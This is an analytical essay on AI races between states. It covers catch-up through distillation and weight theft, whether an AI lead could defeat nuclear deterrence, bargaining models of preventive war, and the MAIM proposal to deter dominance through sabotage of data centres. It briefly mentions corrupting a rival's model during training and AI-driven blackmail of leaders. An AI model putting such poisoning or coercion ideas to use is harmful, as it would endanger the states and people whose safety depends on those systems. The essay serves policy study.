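Following often takes less computing power than leading. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a laggard one year behind can match the leader's old model with a third of the computing power the leader used, and one four months behind can do so with about 70%. Training a model to the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, took about 700 times less computing power by 2026. But the laggard must know the newer methods to get these reductions, and they only help it reach the leader's earlier level.

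Sometimes a demonstration is enough to spread a method. Forethought says that OpenAI made its o1 reasoning model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of performance against the computing power used in answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques.

A laggard can also use distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of a better one. Any developer that sells access to its model runs this risk. Distillation transfers some of the model's abilities without revealing how the developer produced them, so the laggard may still struggle to make the next advance on its own.

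A rival that steals a model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, gets the model without paying to train it. The rival is then behind only by the progress the leader has made since the theft. It still needs chips to run the model on a large scale, and it may lack the data and methods to build a successor. But if the stolen model can do AI research, it may help supply what is missing, and a single theft could then do more to close the gap than years of ordinary copying.

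Open release makes a model available to everyone. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, users have downloaded the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times and made over 180,000 derivatives. The article says that Alibaba released them to attract customers to its cloud services, and that DeepSeek released its models to attract researchers. A developer behind the leader gives up less by releasing its model openly, and the release reduces what the leader can charge.

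A leader can pull ahead by selling its AI widely or by keeping it secret, but it cannot fully do both. Sales bring in revenue to reinvest but give rivals something to copy. Secrecy protects the technology but gives up that revenue, so investors or a government would have to fund years of secret work. Kokotajlo thought they might, since DeepMind had gone years without a profit. Today's projects are much larger and would need much larger sponsors, so a leader is more likely to keep its AI secret in a government-backed race.

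### How large are the leads now?

The Cipher Brief article puts the American lead over China in frontier models at two to three months, down from more than a year, but gives no source for either figure. If capability doubles every four months, American models would have gone from at least 8 times as capable as China's to about 1.4 to 1.7 times. Such comparisons also tend to rely on models that outsiders can test, so they could miss a lead in models that a company uses only internally.

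The article argues that using AI widely matters more than building the best model first, and that China is probably ahead in this. It notes that China accounts for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined. In Sytsma's terms, the United States would lead in x while China led in z. These advantages would work against each other, making it unclear which country was the leader. However, the robot and electricity figures are only indirect evidence, because they show China's capacity to use advanced AI rather than how much it gains from it today.

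A short lead can also disappear before the leading power uses it. According to the article, the American military can take more than a year to certify a new model. If so, a rival three months behind could have a better model by the time the first one enters service.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether the first country to build AGI could dominate the others. Advocates of racing assume that AGI would bring overwhelming economic and technological superiority, and that military superiority would follow. If they are wrong, the losers could still resist the winner together and might eventually catch up, so coming second would be much less frightening.

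A power that builds AGI four months before its rival may be only twice as capable at that moment. To become dominant, it would have to accelerate, keep its rival four months behind, and turn better software into factories, robots and energy, all before the rival's own AGI began to have the same effects. Forethought calculated that a single company with $1 trillion of physical capital and a nine-month monopoly on frontier AI would have to double that capital every month to overtake the rest of the world's $400 trillion. Forethought first estimated that physical capital would double about once a year just after AGI, which would leave the company with $1.7 trillion by the end of the nine months. It later judged much faster doubling more plausible, because a burst of software progress might come first and produce AI well beyond AGI.

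## Can a large lead defeat a nuclear-armed rival?

A leading power whose economy had outgrown all others would still face rivals with nuclear weapons. A rival with a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate, can deter the leader without matching its army or income if it can destroy more than the leader is willing to lose.

The American economy is about 15 times as large as that of nuclear-armed Russia, but the United States has little leverage over Russia on the matters Russia cares about most. In the Perry World House collection, the political scientist James Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet is quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear weapons. North Korea is a weaker example than Russia, because nobody invaded it in the half-century before its first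 nuclear test in 2006 either.

Some writers expect superintelligence to remove this obstacle. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that AI could rupture the balance of power, and compares the only state with superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that Hendrycks et al. don't explain precisely how this would happen. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) offers an explanation, that AI could make the necessary weapons and sensors cheap.

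Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, disagreed in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. They see three ways to defeat a second strike: destroy the rival's weapons, stop it from ordering their use, or intercept them in flight.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies rely mainly on sound, and a modern submarine makes very little noise compared with the ocean around it. According to Winter-Levy, nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide.

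AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that human analysts would miss. Pimpale proposes large constellations of satellites, some with radar and others with lasers. Radar can pick up a moving submarine's wake in certain conditions, and lasers can detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then have to follow each submarine, because satellites would detect it only from time to time.

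A rival can respond cheaply by jamming the sensors or playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China also keep their submarines near home, where they can protect them. Fearon relays a suggestion that the nuclear powers could put submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where foreign submarine hunters could not reach them.

The leader would have to destroy all of its rival's submarines at about the same time. If it had a 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and the chances were independent, it would have a 60% chance of destroying them all. By Winter-Levy's count, a single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. During the Cold War, from the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, but it was never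 good enough to make a disarming strike possible.

Mobile launchers are easier targets. Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places. The United States probably has more satellite images than its analysts can study, and AI sorts images well. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, so darkness and cloud would no longer hide the launchers. RAND held workshops on the subject in 2017, and Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reported their warning that even a modest improvement in combining data about enemy missiles might matter a great deal.

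Here too the countermeasures are simple. A state can put netting over its roads, build decoy trucks or make its launchers drive faster. A launcher that can travel twice as far after its last sighting could be anywhere in an area up to four times as large. In most published models, the attacker bombards that whole area with nuclear warheads, which it has in limited supply.

The RAND researcher Edward Geist goes further, arguing that even the most advanced computer may be unable to combine the sensor data well enough for a disarming strike. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far. Geist also expects AI to help the side that is hiding, since it can design better deceptions. He calls this a "fog of war machine", according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

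### Stopping the order to retaliate

A cyberattack might disable a rival's early-warning systems or delay its orders. Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible way for AI to weaken command and control, and the hardest to assess from outside. AI would help much less against command bunkers. Some are 700 metres underground and would probably survive a direct hit even if the attacker knew exactly where they were.

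Fearon expects any disruption of communications to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the rival recovered. States can also isolate their nuclear networks more thoroughly and prepare for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if the national leadership was gone. Pimpale accepts that a rival's launch systems are unlikely to be open to outright hacking, but thinks AI could still confuse them long enough to matter.

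### The arithmetic of interception

Suppose the rival manages to launch 100 warheads and the leader has a 95% chance of intercepting each one. On average, five get through. If each interception succeeds or fails independently, the chance that none gets through is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. For an even chance of stopping all 100, the leader would need a 99.3% chance of intercepting each warhead, and for a 90% chance it would need 99.9%.

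A first strike would reduce the number that the defence had to face. For a rival with 500 warheads, the average number that arrive is 500 × (share that survives the strike) × (share that gets past the defence):

| Share destroyed before launch | 80% intercepted | 95% intercepted | 99% intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 50 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| **90%** | 10 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| **99%** | 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

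Combining a first strike with missile defence is powerful, but both parts have to work. If one submarine escapes with 200 warheads, a defence that intercepts 95% of them still lets ten through. Interceptors may also fail together, since a decoy that fools one may fool the rest.

Land-based missiles take less than 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, at about 20 times the speed of sound. AI could improve missile defence by predicting the missiles' paths better, helping to tell warheads from decoys and designing lighter interceptors. But it would have to learn what the decoys look like from data that the rival has good reason to hide or falsify. The rival could also use weapons that avoid missile defences. Russia, for example, is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can reportedly travel thousands of miles.

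### Can a leader simply outspend its rival?

Pimpale argues that expense has always been the real barrier to a disarming strike, and that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. In his example, a defender whose interceptors cost $10 million each loses a spending contest against a rival whose missiles cost $1 million each, but would win if AI reduced the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's costs stayed the same.

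The example requires a hundredfold cut in the interceptor's price, though. A tenfold cut would only make it equal to the missile's. Decoys would help the rival further. Suppose the rival adds ten decoys to each missile, at $10,000 apiece, and the defence can't tell them from the warhead. The missile now costs $1.1 million, and shooting at all 11 objects with $100,000 interceptors also costs $1.1 million.

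Even the tenfold cut is hard to justify from Pimpale's evidence, which includes the accounts of the rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and overheads make up about 50% to 70% of their spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, the companies would also have to cut their production costs, which include welding, assembly and materials, by roughly 70% to 80%. Pimpale points out that components could become cheaper too. For example, a device that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost more than $100,000 but contain parts worth a few thousand.

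A very rich leader wouldn't need favourable prices. If its income were 100 times its rival's, as in the most severe cases in Sytsma's simulations, it could spend ten times as much countering each missile as the rival spent building it, and still afford the contest. The rival would have to rely on weapons that the leader could not find or stop at any price. The leader's greater income is a stronger argument for Pimpale's conclusion than falling costs are.

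Building all this would also take time, and other states would see it happening. Winter-Levy says missile defences take years to develop. But rivals might not notice if AI suddenly made the leader much better at analysing intelligence it already collected. If AI improved faster than rivals could respond, the leader might briefly be able to disarm them. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a very fast takeoff could change their conclusion, although they expect military testing and political decisions to remain slow.

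### How sure would the leader have to be?

Suppose retaliation would be nine times as bad for the leading power as domination would be good. A first strike is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 90%. The leading power's AI estimates the chance at 99%, but its president thinks there is a 20% chance that the rival's decoys have fooled the AI, in which case the strike would fail. That lowers the chance of success to 0.8 × 0.99, or about 79%, so the president should not attack.

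Nobody could remove this doubt with a full rehearsal, because a test against the rival's real forces might look like the start of a war. Fearon does not see how even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the odds of success for an operation with thousands of uncertain steps and no realistic trial. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes the middle position that a large technological lead could make a disarming strike possible, but not certain enough to succeed to justify the risk.

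A leader might also refuse to kill millions of people. Pimpale expects this reluctance to weaken because accurate missiles could destroy their targets with much smaller nuclear warheads. He estimates that such an attack could kill tens of thousands. That estimate is most plausible for missile silos, which don't move. An attacker that couldn't track a mobile launcher continuously would know only roughly where it was, and would still have to destroy a large area to hit it.

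Strategists disagree about whether partial success is worth having. Most academic specialists think a handful of warheads would be devastating enough to deter anyone. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the grounds that losing two cities is much better than losing twenty.

Being able to stop most of a rival's warheads could help the leader win a dispute even if nobody attacked. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Suppose each side can launch 100 warheads, and each one that lands does 1 unit of damage. In a dispute worth 2 units to the leader and 10 to its rival, the leader will accept a risk of war of up to 2% and the rival up to 10%, so the leader backs down. If the leader can intercept 95% of the rival's warheads, it would suffer only 5 units of damage in a war. It will then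 accept a risk of up to 40%, while the rival's limit is still 10%, so the rival backs down.

The rival would risk more to keep its independence. If it values independence at 50, it will accept a risk of up to 50%, and the leader will still back down unless it values control of the rival at more than 2.5. A leaky defence could therefore let the leader win lesser disputes without letting it dominate the rival. The example favours the defence, because the first five warheads would probably hit the largest cities and do much more than 5% of the damage.

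### Dominance without a war

A leader might try to get its way without provoking retaliation. *Superpowers and AGI*, published by the Center for a New American Security in August 2026, considers how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power and influence as AGI develops. Each peaceful route to dominance could also weaken the leader.

A leader gains influence if other countries depend on its AI to run their factories and hospitals. But each threat to cut them off gives them a reason to build or buy an alternative. Sanctions have a poor record against nuclear powers. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, ten times the gap that Sytsma uses to mark his extreme cases, and still can't make North Korea give up what it most values.

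Nuclear weapons are better at protecting what a country already has than at securing its share of future growth. If the leader claimed most of the solar system's energy, as Forethought imagines, a rival would lose no territory. To stop the leader, the rival would have to threaten nuclear war over something it had never owned, and the leader might not believe the threat.

Cyber coercion would let the leading power threaten a rival's power grid or banks. Fearon replies that this only adds another way to hurt a country that nuclear weapons can already destroy, and that the rival could answer a large enough threat with a nuclear one. He concedes that if only one side could disable enemy communications and block every intrusion, this could greatly strengthen its conventional attack, at least in the short run.

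Persuasion and political subversion might remove a country's will to retaliate while leaving its weapons intact. Fearon thinks AI-driven propaganda is more likely to produce distrust and division than mass obedience. The distrust could also spread in the attacking country, since small groups there would have the same tools. But he admits he has no answer if AI could reliably brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. His confidence in deterrence depends on the judgment that no AI will be able to do this, which is much harder to check than a claim about submarines because it involves predicting how people will behave.

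*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* also mentions salami-slicing, in which the leader takes its rival's power in pieces, each too small to be worth a nuclear war. Suppose the rival values its independence at 50 and the leader takes it in ten slices of 5. In the auction above, a rival that judges each slice separately will accept only a 5% risk of war to stop it, and the leader can outbid it ten times. If the rival realizes the first concession will lead to the other nine, it should treat the first slice as worth 50 and resist at once. The tactic works best when the slices look unrelated, such as a trade concession, a shared data standard and a change of minister.

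### The American nuclear monopoly

From August 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It did not come to dominate the world, and it had limited means and limited will to do so.

According to figures later declassified by the American government, the United States had only 2 atomic bombs at the end of 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. In 1948 only about thirty bombers could carry one. In May 1949 a committee of American officers led by Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry, but did not expect it to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

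The American nuclear monopoly was not much use for coercion either. The Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe, and in June 1948 it blockaded West Berlin. The United States sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but the blockade lasted until the following May.

Some people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly while it lasted. In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. President Truman did neither. Winter-Levy says American leaders did not want another war and doubted the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack.

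It is hard to tell from these years whether lack of means or lack of will mattered more, because either was enough to prevent a war. The year after the monopoly ended is more informative. By the end of 1950 the United States had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union probably had about five. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the administration disowned the speech. A shortage of bombs no longer explains this restraint, but lack of will may not fully explain it either, because the Soviet army could still have overrun much of Europe.

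In June 1946 the United States also offered to give up its nuclear monopoly. Its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage all dangerous atomic activity, beginning with the mines. The authority would inspect every country, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. In Bostrom's terms, this would have been a small step toward a singleton created by treaty.

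The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on whether controls or disarmament should come first. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would destroy its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs before any controls. Each proposal required one side to give up its protection and trust the other to keep its word later. The Soviet Union was also building its own bomb and objected to losing its veto, while the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific within weeks of making the offer. In the vote that December, ten countries supported the plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan then failed in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

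In July 1949 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month. A leader in AI that put off deciding how to use its advantage could also overestimate how much time it had, especially if its rival was working in secret.

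## Would a state falling behind attack first?

The United States let its nuclear monopoly end rather than attack the Soviet Union. A state falling behind in AI could face a similar choice. It could deploy its own AI early, as in Tan's model, or launch a preventive attack, using force or sabotage to stop its rival from becoming stronger.

### Why a deal can fail

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is normally a peaceful settlement that both would prefer. James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states sometimes fail to reach one. Each side may know things that the other doesn't, so both expect to win. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later be able to gain by breaking it. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), traced several kinds of war to commitment problems that arise when power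 shifts fast enough.

Suppose a rising state, A, and a declining state, B, divide a prize worth 1 every year. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize from then on. A would win a war today with probability p, and a war next year or later with a higher probability, p′. A war lowers A's payoff by c_A and B's by c_B every year, starting in the year it breaks out. A payoff next year is worth δ times as much as the same payoff today, where δ is a little below 1.

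If B fights now, it expects 1 − p − c_B a year. If it waits, the most it can get this year is the whole prize, which A might give up to keep the peace. From next year, A could get p′ − c_A a year by fighting and will not settle for less, so B can get at most 1 − p′ + c_A. With discounting, this year counts for 1 − δ of the total and all later years count for δ. B therefore fights if

1 − p − c_B > (1 − δ) + δ(1 − p′ + c_A),

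which simplifies to

δp′ − p > c_B + δc_A.

The left side is the shift in power and the right side is the losses from war. If p = 0.5, p′ = 0.95 and δ = 0.95, the left side is 0.40. If each state loses 0.1 a year from war, the right side is 0.195, so B attacks. If each loses 0.25 a year, the right side is 0.49 and peace is possible.

If war lowers each state's payoff by 0.1 a year, both states would gain if A kept a promise to divide the prize equally for ever, because each would get 0.5 a year instead of the 0.4 it expects from war. But once A has a 95% chance of winning, it can expect 0.85 a year from breaking the promise and fighting. B can foresee this, so it has no reason to trust the promise.

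When the condition holds, no deal can prevent the war. Even when it doesn't, peace depends on how much A demands later, because the formula assumes that A will settle for what it could get by fighting. If A instead uses the threat of war to take everything, B does better by attacking now whenever c_B is below δ − p, which is 0.45 in this example. B would then attack even if c_B were 0.25.

The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If A's chance of winning rose from 0.5 to 0.95 in ten equal yearly steps, the left side would never exceed 0.02, and even a war that did fairly little damage would not be worth fighting. A can compensate B a little each year for a slow decline, but compensating B for a sudden collapse would take more than one year's prize.

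A rival's decisive strategic advantage (DSA) would be an extreme case, because p′ would be close to 1 and might get there within months. A DSA could also reduce c_A, the burden of a later war on A. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguishes a DSA from an "overwhelming strategic advantage", with which a state could get its way with negligible harm to itself, and points out that a state with only a DSA might still decide that subduing China was not worth the trouble. If c_A falls to zero, B attacks whenever c_B is below 0.40.

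A might be able to limit its own actions in advance. Delaney suggests that the United States could build into its AI models a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments, and make them block any attempt to build a successor without that rule. He doubts that Washington would agree to this. China would also need some way to confirm that the models had the rule and that nobody could remove it.

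### War or sabotage

Nuclear weapons raise the right side of the condition. If a nuclear war cost each state 5 a year, the right side would be 9.75. The left side cannot exceed 1, so no shift in power would justify such a war.

B would lose much less from sabotage than from war. Suppose a cyberattack has a 30% chance of delaying A's rise by a year, and that B would then keep half of next year's prize instead of 5% of it. The expected gain is 0.3 × 0.45 × 0.95, or about 0.13. A nuclear war that lowers B's payoff by 5 a year lowers it by 100 in total after discounting. If the cyberattack itself uses almost no resources, B gains from it as long as the risk of starting a nuclear war is below about 0.13%. If the attack had a 30% chance of stopping A's rise for good, B could accept a risk of up to about 2.6%.

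A nuclear-armed state that is falling behind therefore has a reason to prefer attacks that are unlikely to escalate, even if they only delay the leader. It will accept more risk if it expects to lose everything, and less if it thinks it can catch up by stealing or copying the leader's AI.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues want to base a system of deterrence on this temptation, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Any state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so it would hold back. They argue that rivals would have reason to sabotage it even if they trusted the leader's intentions, because the leader might lose control of its AI.

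A state falling behind would threaten the leader's AI project rather than its cities. It could start with espionage and covert interference with the development of a model, then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and then to physical strikes on the same targets. Escalating further would risk a general war. Starting with the mildest steps gives the leader a chance to stop or negotiate.

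Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain why the threat should work. Frontier AI requires billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and foreign powers could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing all these weaknesses would use up much of the time the leading state was trying to gain.

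MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction, which relies on retaliation against a known attacker. Under MAIM, a state instead disables the dangerous project before it succeeds, and the sabotage can work even if nobody learns who did it.

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that states will threaten and sabotage one another in this way. They also recommend making the arrangement more stable, for example by agreeing on limits and building data centres away from cities. Their critics often treat the prediction and the recommendation separately. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the arrangement will hold for some years, until states can verify an agreement.

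Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps, with the United States in the lead. He gives a 70% chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he thinks it 60% likely that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. If that happened, he thinks it 60% likely that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that China's attacks cause the delay and the United States backs down. There is also a 17% chance that the attacks cause the delay and the United States does not back down. These are one researcher's judgements, but if they are reasonable, both outcomes are worrying.

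### Red lines and false alarms

AI improves gradually, unlike a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the leading state could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. *Refining MAIM*, a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats a clearly communicated red line as a requirement for deterrence.

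Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research and development, which they call "intelligence recursion", as a red line. They add that a threat can work without a precise limit. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Delaney's example is Russian aircraft near NATO territory, where nobody has specified exactly what would get one shot down.

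Both examples involve an act that the other side can see. Automated research happens inside a company, where the share done by AI can rise from half to nearly all without any visible event. A leader could also keep a few people involved in the research and claim that it had not crossed the line. Recursion is a better red line than "AGI", but a state would need inside information to enforce it.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states would have that information, because spies can count chips and data centres more easily than they can detect a new algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because the company needed much less hardware than they had expected. A state could also see a threat that doesn't exist. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud-computing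 service, the United States might conclude that China was racing to build superintelligence.

Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real bids for dominance were rare. Suppose 5% of large projects are real bids, and a spy agency recognizes 90% of those but mistakes 10% of the harmless projects for bids. Out of 1,000 projects, it would raise the alarm over 45 real bids and 95 harmless projects, so only about a third of its alarms would be correct. A government might still attack on those odds if it thought missing a real bid was more than about twice as bad as attacking a harmless project.

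A state that spies on a rival's laboratory to judge the danger can use the same access to steal the rival's methods, and the rival cannot tell which it intends. Arnold also expects states to spread false information to make their projects look less advanced. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that a cyberattack could secretly compromise a state's forces. Both sides might then enter a crisis expecting to win, which is Fearon's other cause of war.

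Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They see the threat of sabotage as a reason for states to accept inspections, which would improve visibility. They are right that MAIM doesn't create the fear. But a doctrine that treats sabotage as a normal response makes it easier to act on a false alarm, and the inspections that would reduce the errors do not yet exist. Until they do, states would have to rely on espionage alone.

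RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking large risks while they don't know how large the danger is or when it might come.

### Projects that are hard to stop

A data centre is easy to find, but destroying one may not end a project. Wildeford and Delaney note that the owner can rebuild it or move the work elsewhere, and that developers may learn to train a model across many smaller sites. A determined government could also build underground. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

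The number of targets depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker might need to hit hundreds of sites to end a country's AI industry. Delaying one project by six months might only require hitting the few data centres that can train the largest models, as long as these remain few. An attacker could also make the leader doubt its own models. Delaney suggests that China could corrupt an American model during training, or just claim to have done so, and the United States might then hesitate to use the model for military work.

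Theft can serve the same purpose. One commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article, who defends MAIM, counts stealing a model as maiming because it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft destroys nothing and may go unnoticed, so the risk of escalation is low. But it gives more actors access to dangerous AI and does not end the race.

Supporters of MAIM want states to leave their projects open to sabotage as a way of reassuring rivals. Delaney lists the policies that follow for someone who prefers MAIM to an American race, including avoiding the highest level of cybersecurity. Governments would find this hard to adopt, because weak defences also help criminals and any third country that wants to steal the model.

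The threat may also be too weak to deter. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), an early critique of MAIM, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argue, as quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, that a state that halts its project loses about as much as a state whose rivals destroy it. If so, even a 10% chance of finishing before anyone intervenes makes continuing worthwhile, unless the money the state would waste is worth more than that chance. Nuclear deterrence doesn't have this weakness, because a country that refrains from attacking keeps its cities.

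Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage is useful even against a state that continues anyway. That state would have to spend money and time on protection, and it might choose slower methods that alarm its rivals less. If it rejected every demand to negotiate, its rivals would learn that its intentions were hostile. These effects might slow a race, but a state that knows its rival is hostile and can't stop it by sabotage may start to consider war.

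### If progress is sudden

MAIM works only if a rival has enough time to notice the danger, decide how to respond and act. Hendrycks and Khoja report that, in most projections, an intelligence recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence. David Abecassis of MIRI thinks it could take days to weeks.

Suppose a rival needs two months to detect a recursion and another month to prepare its attack. If the recursion takes a year, the rival has nine months to send warnings and try milder measures first. If the recursion takes four months, the rival has only one month and would probably skip most of those steps. If the recursion takes six weeks, the rival can stop it only by attacking before the recursion begins.

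Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states could set an earlier red line to allow more time. But an earlier line means acting when the danger is less clear, and a larger number of ordinary projects would cross it. A state that feared a recursion lasting only six weeks would have to attack a company based on what it might do next.

Arnold describes how fear of an attack could provoke one. A state near superintelligence expects its rival to attack, so it considers attacking first, and the rival knows this. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds that the threat of sabotage would give a state a reason to hurry, because if it finished building superintelligence before anyone attacked, it could then block the attack.

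### Escalation

Even a limited attack on a data centre could start a larger war. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, under which the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja use this kind of threat to show that vague red lines like MAIM's can work. But if such a threat has protected the American power grid, it might also protect American data centres, which would make China's threat to sabotage them, on which MAIM relies, less credible.

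Current norms also favour the leader, because governments regard training an AI model as legitimate and a missile strike on another country's companies as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that attempting to dominate everyone else is the real aggression, and that ideas about what is acceptable can change. They note that nobody in 1930 would have taken mutual assured destruction seriously. But nuclear strategy changed after two cities had been destroyed, whereas states would have to change their view of AI before any comparable demonstration, and at about the same time as each other. If only China came to see a training run as an act of war, it would regard its attack as self-defence, but the United States would regard it as unprovoked.

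Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States hardens its data centres, conceals its progress and promises massive retaliation for any sabotage. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed limits. A rival that expected an American DSA would lose sabotage as an option and have to choose between submission and war. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly argue that Russia, whose AI industry is weak, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' AI.

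### When the leader attacks

The leading state may be more tempted to attack than one falling behind. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that shape the pressure for preventive war and applies them to AGI. The later RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines three scenarios and finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

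The bargaining model suggests why. A state that alone has AGI is strong now but will decline relative to its rivals once they get it too. Suppose a rival would have a 5% chance of winning a war today and a 50% chance after building its own AGI. The left side of the condition is then 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05, or about 0.43, slightly more than the laggard's 0.40. The leader would also have better weapons, and so a lower cost of war, and it would know what AGI can do, while a laggard that attacks in advance has to rely on a forecast.

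Some American analysts have already considered such an attack. The security analyst Jacob Stokes wrote that if China unexpectedly came close to AGI first, the American government should consider military strikes on the data centres involved, possibly before China succeeded. In that scenario, the United States has led for years and attacks when it is about to lose its lead.

A government that has never thought about a DSA has no reason to fight over one. In *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) concludes from the RAND research that there is a case for explaining powerful AI to policymakers but also a case for saying little, because officials who understand what is at stake may be more willing to attack. Saying little would help only until AI's power became obvious, and officials would then have to decide what to do with no preparation.

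### Attacks on nuclear programmes

States have attacked other countries' nuclear programmes for much the same reason that they might attack an AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's programme.

| Attack | Immediate damage | What the target did next |
|---|---|---|
| **Osirak, 1981** | Israeli aircraft destroyed an Iraqi reactor before it began operating | Iraq pursued a bomb in secret |
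| **Stuxnet, discovered in 2010** | Malware wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges | Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium |
| **Iran, June 2025** | Israel and the United States damaged the main enrichment sites, and Israel killed leading scientists | Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and suspended cooperation with inspectors |

The raid on Osirak is a warning that attacking first can backfire. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid set off a secret nuclear weapons programme where none had existed, and that Iraq was close to a nuclear capability ten years later. The Gulf War of 1991 and the inspections that followed ended that programme. A country whose data centres were attacked might likewise commit to an AI project it had only been considering, and hide it better.

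Stuxnet fits the lower rungs of the MAIM escalation ladder. Investigators and journalists attributed it to the United States and Israel, but neither government officially admitted responsibility, and Iran did not respond with military force. Keeping the attack covert limited its effect, and Iran recovered within months.

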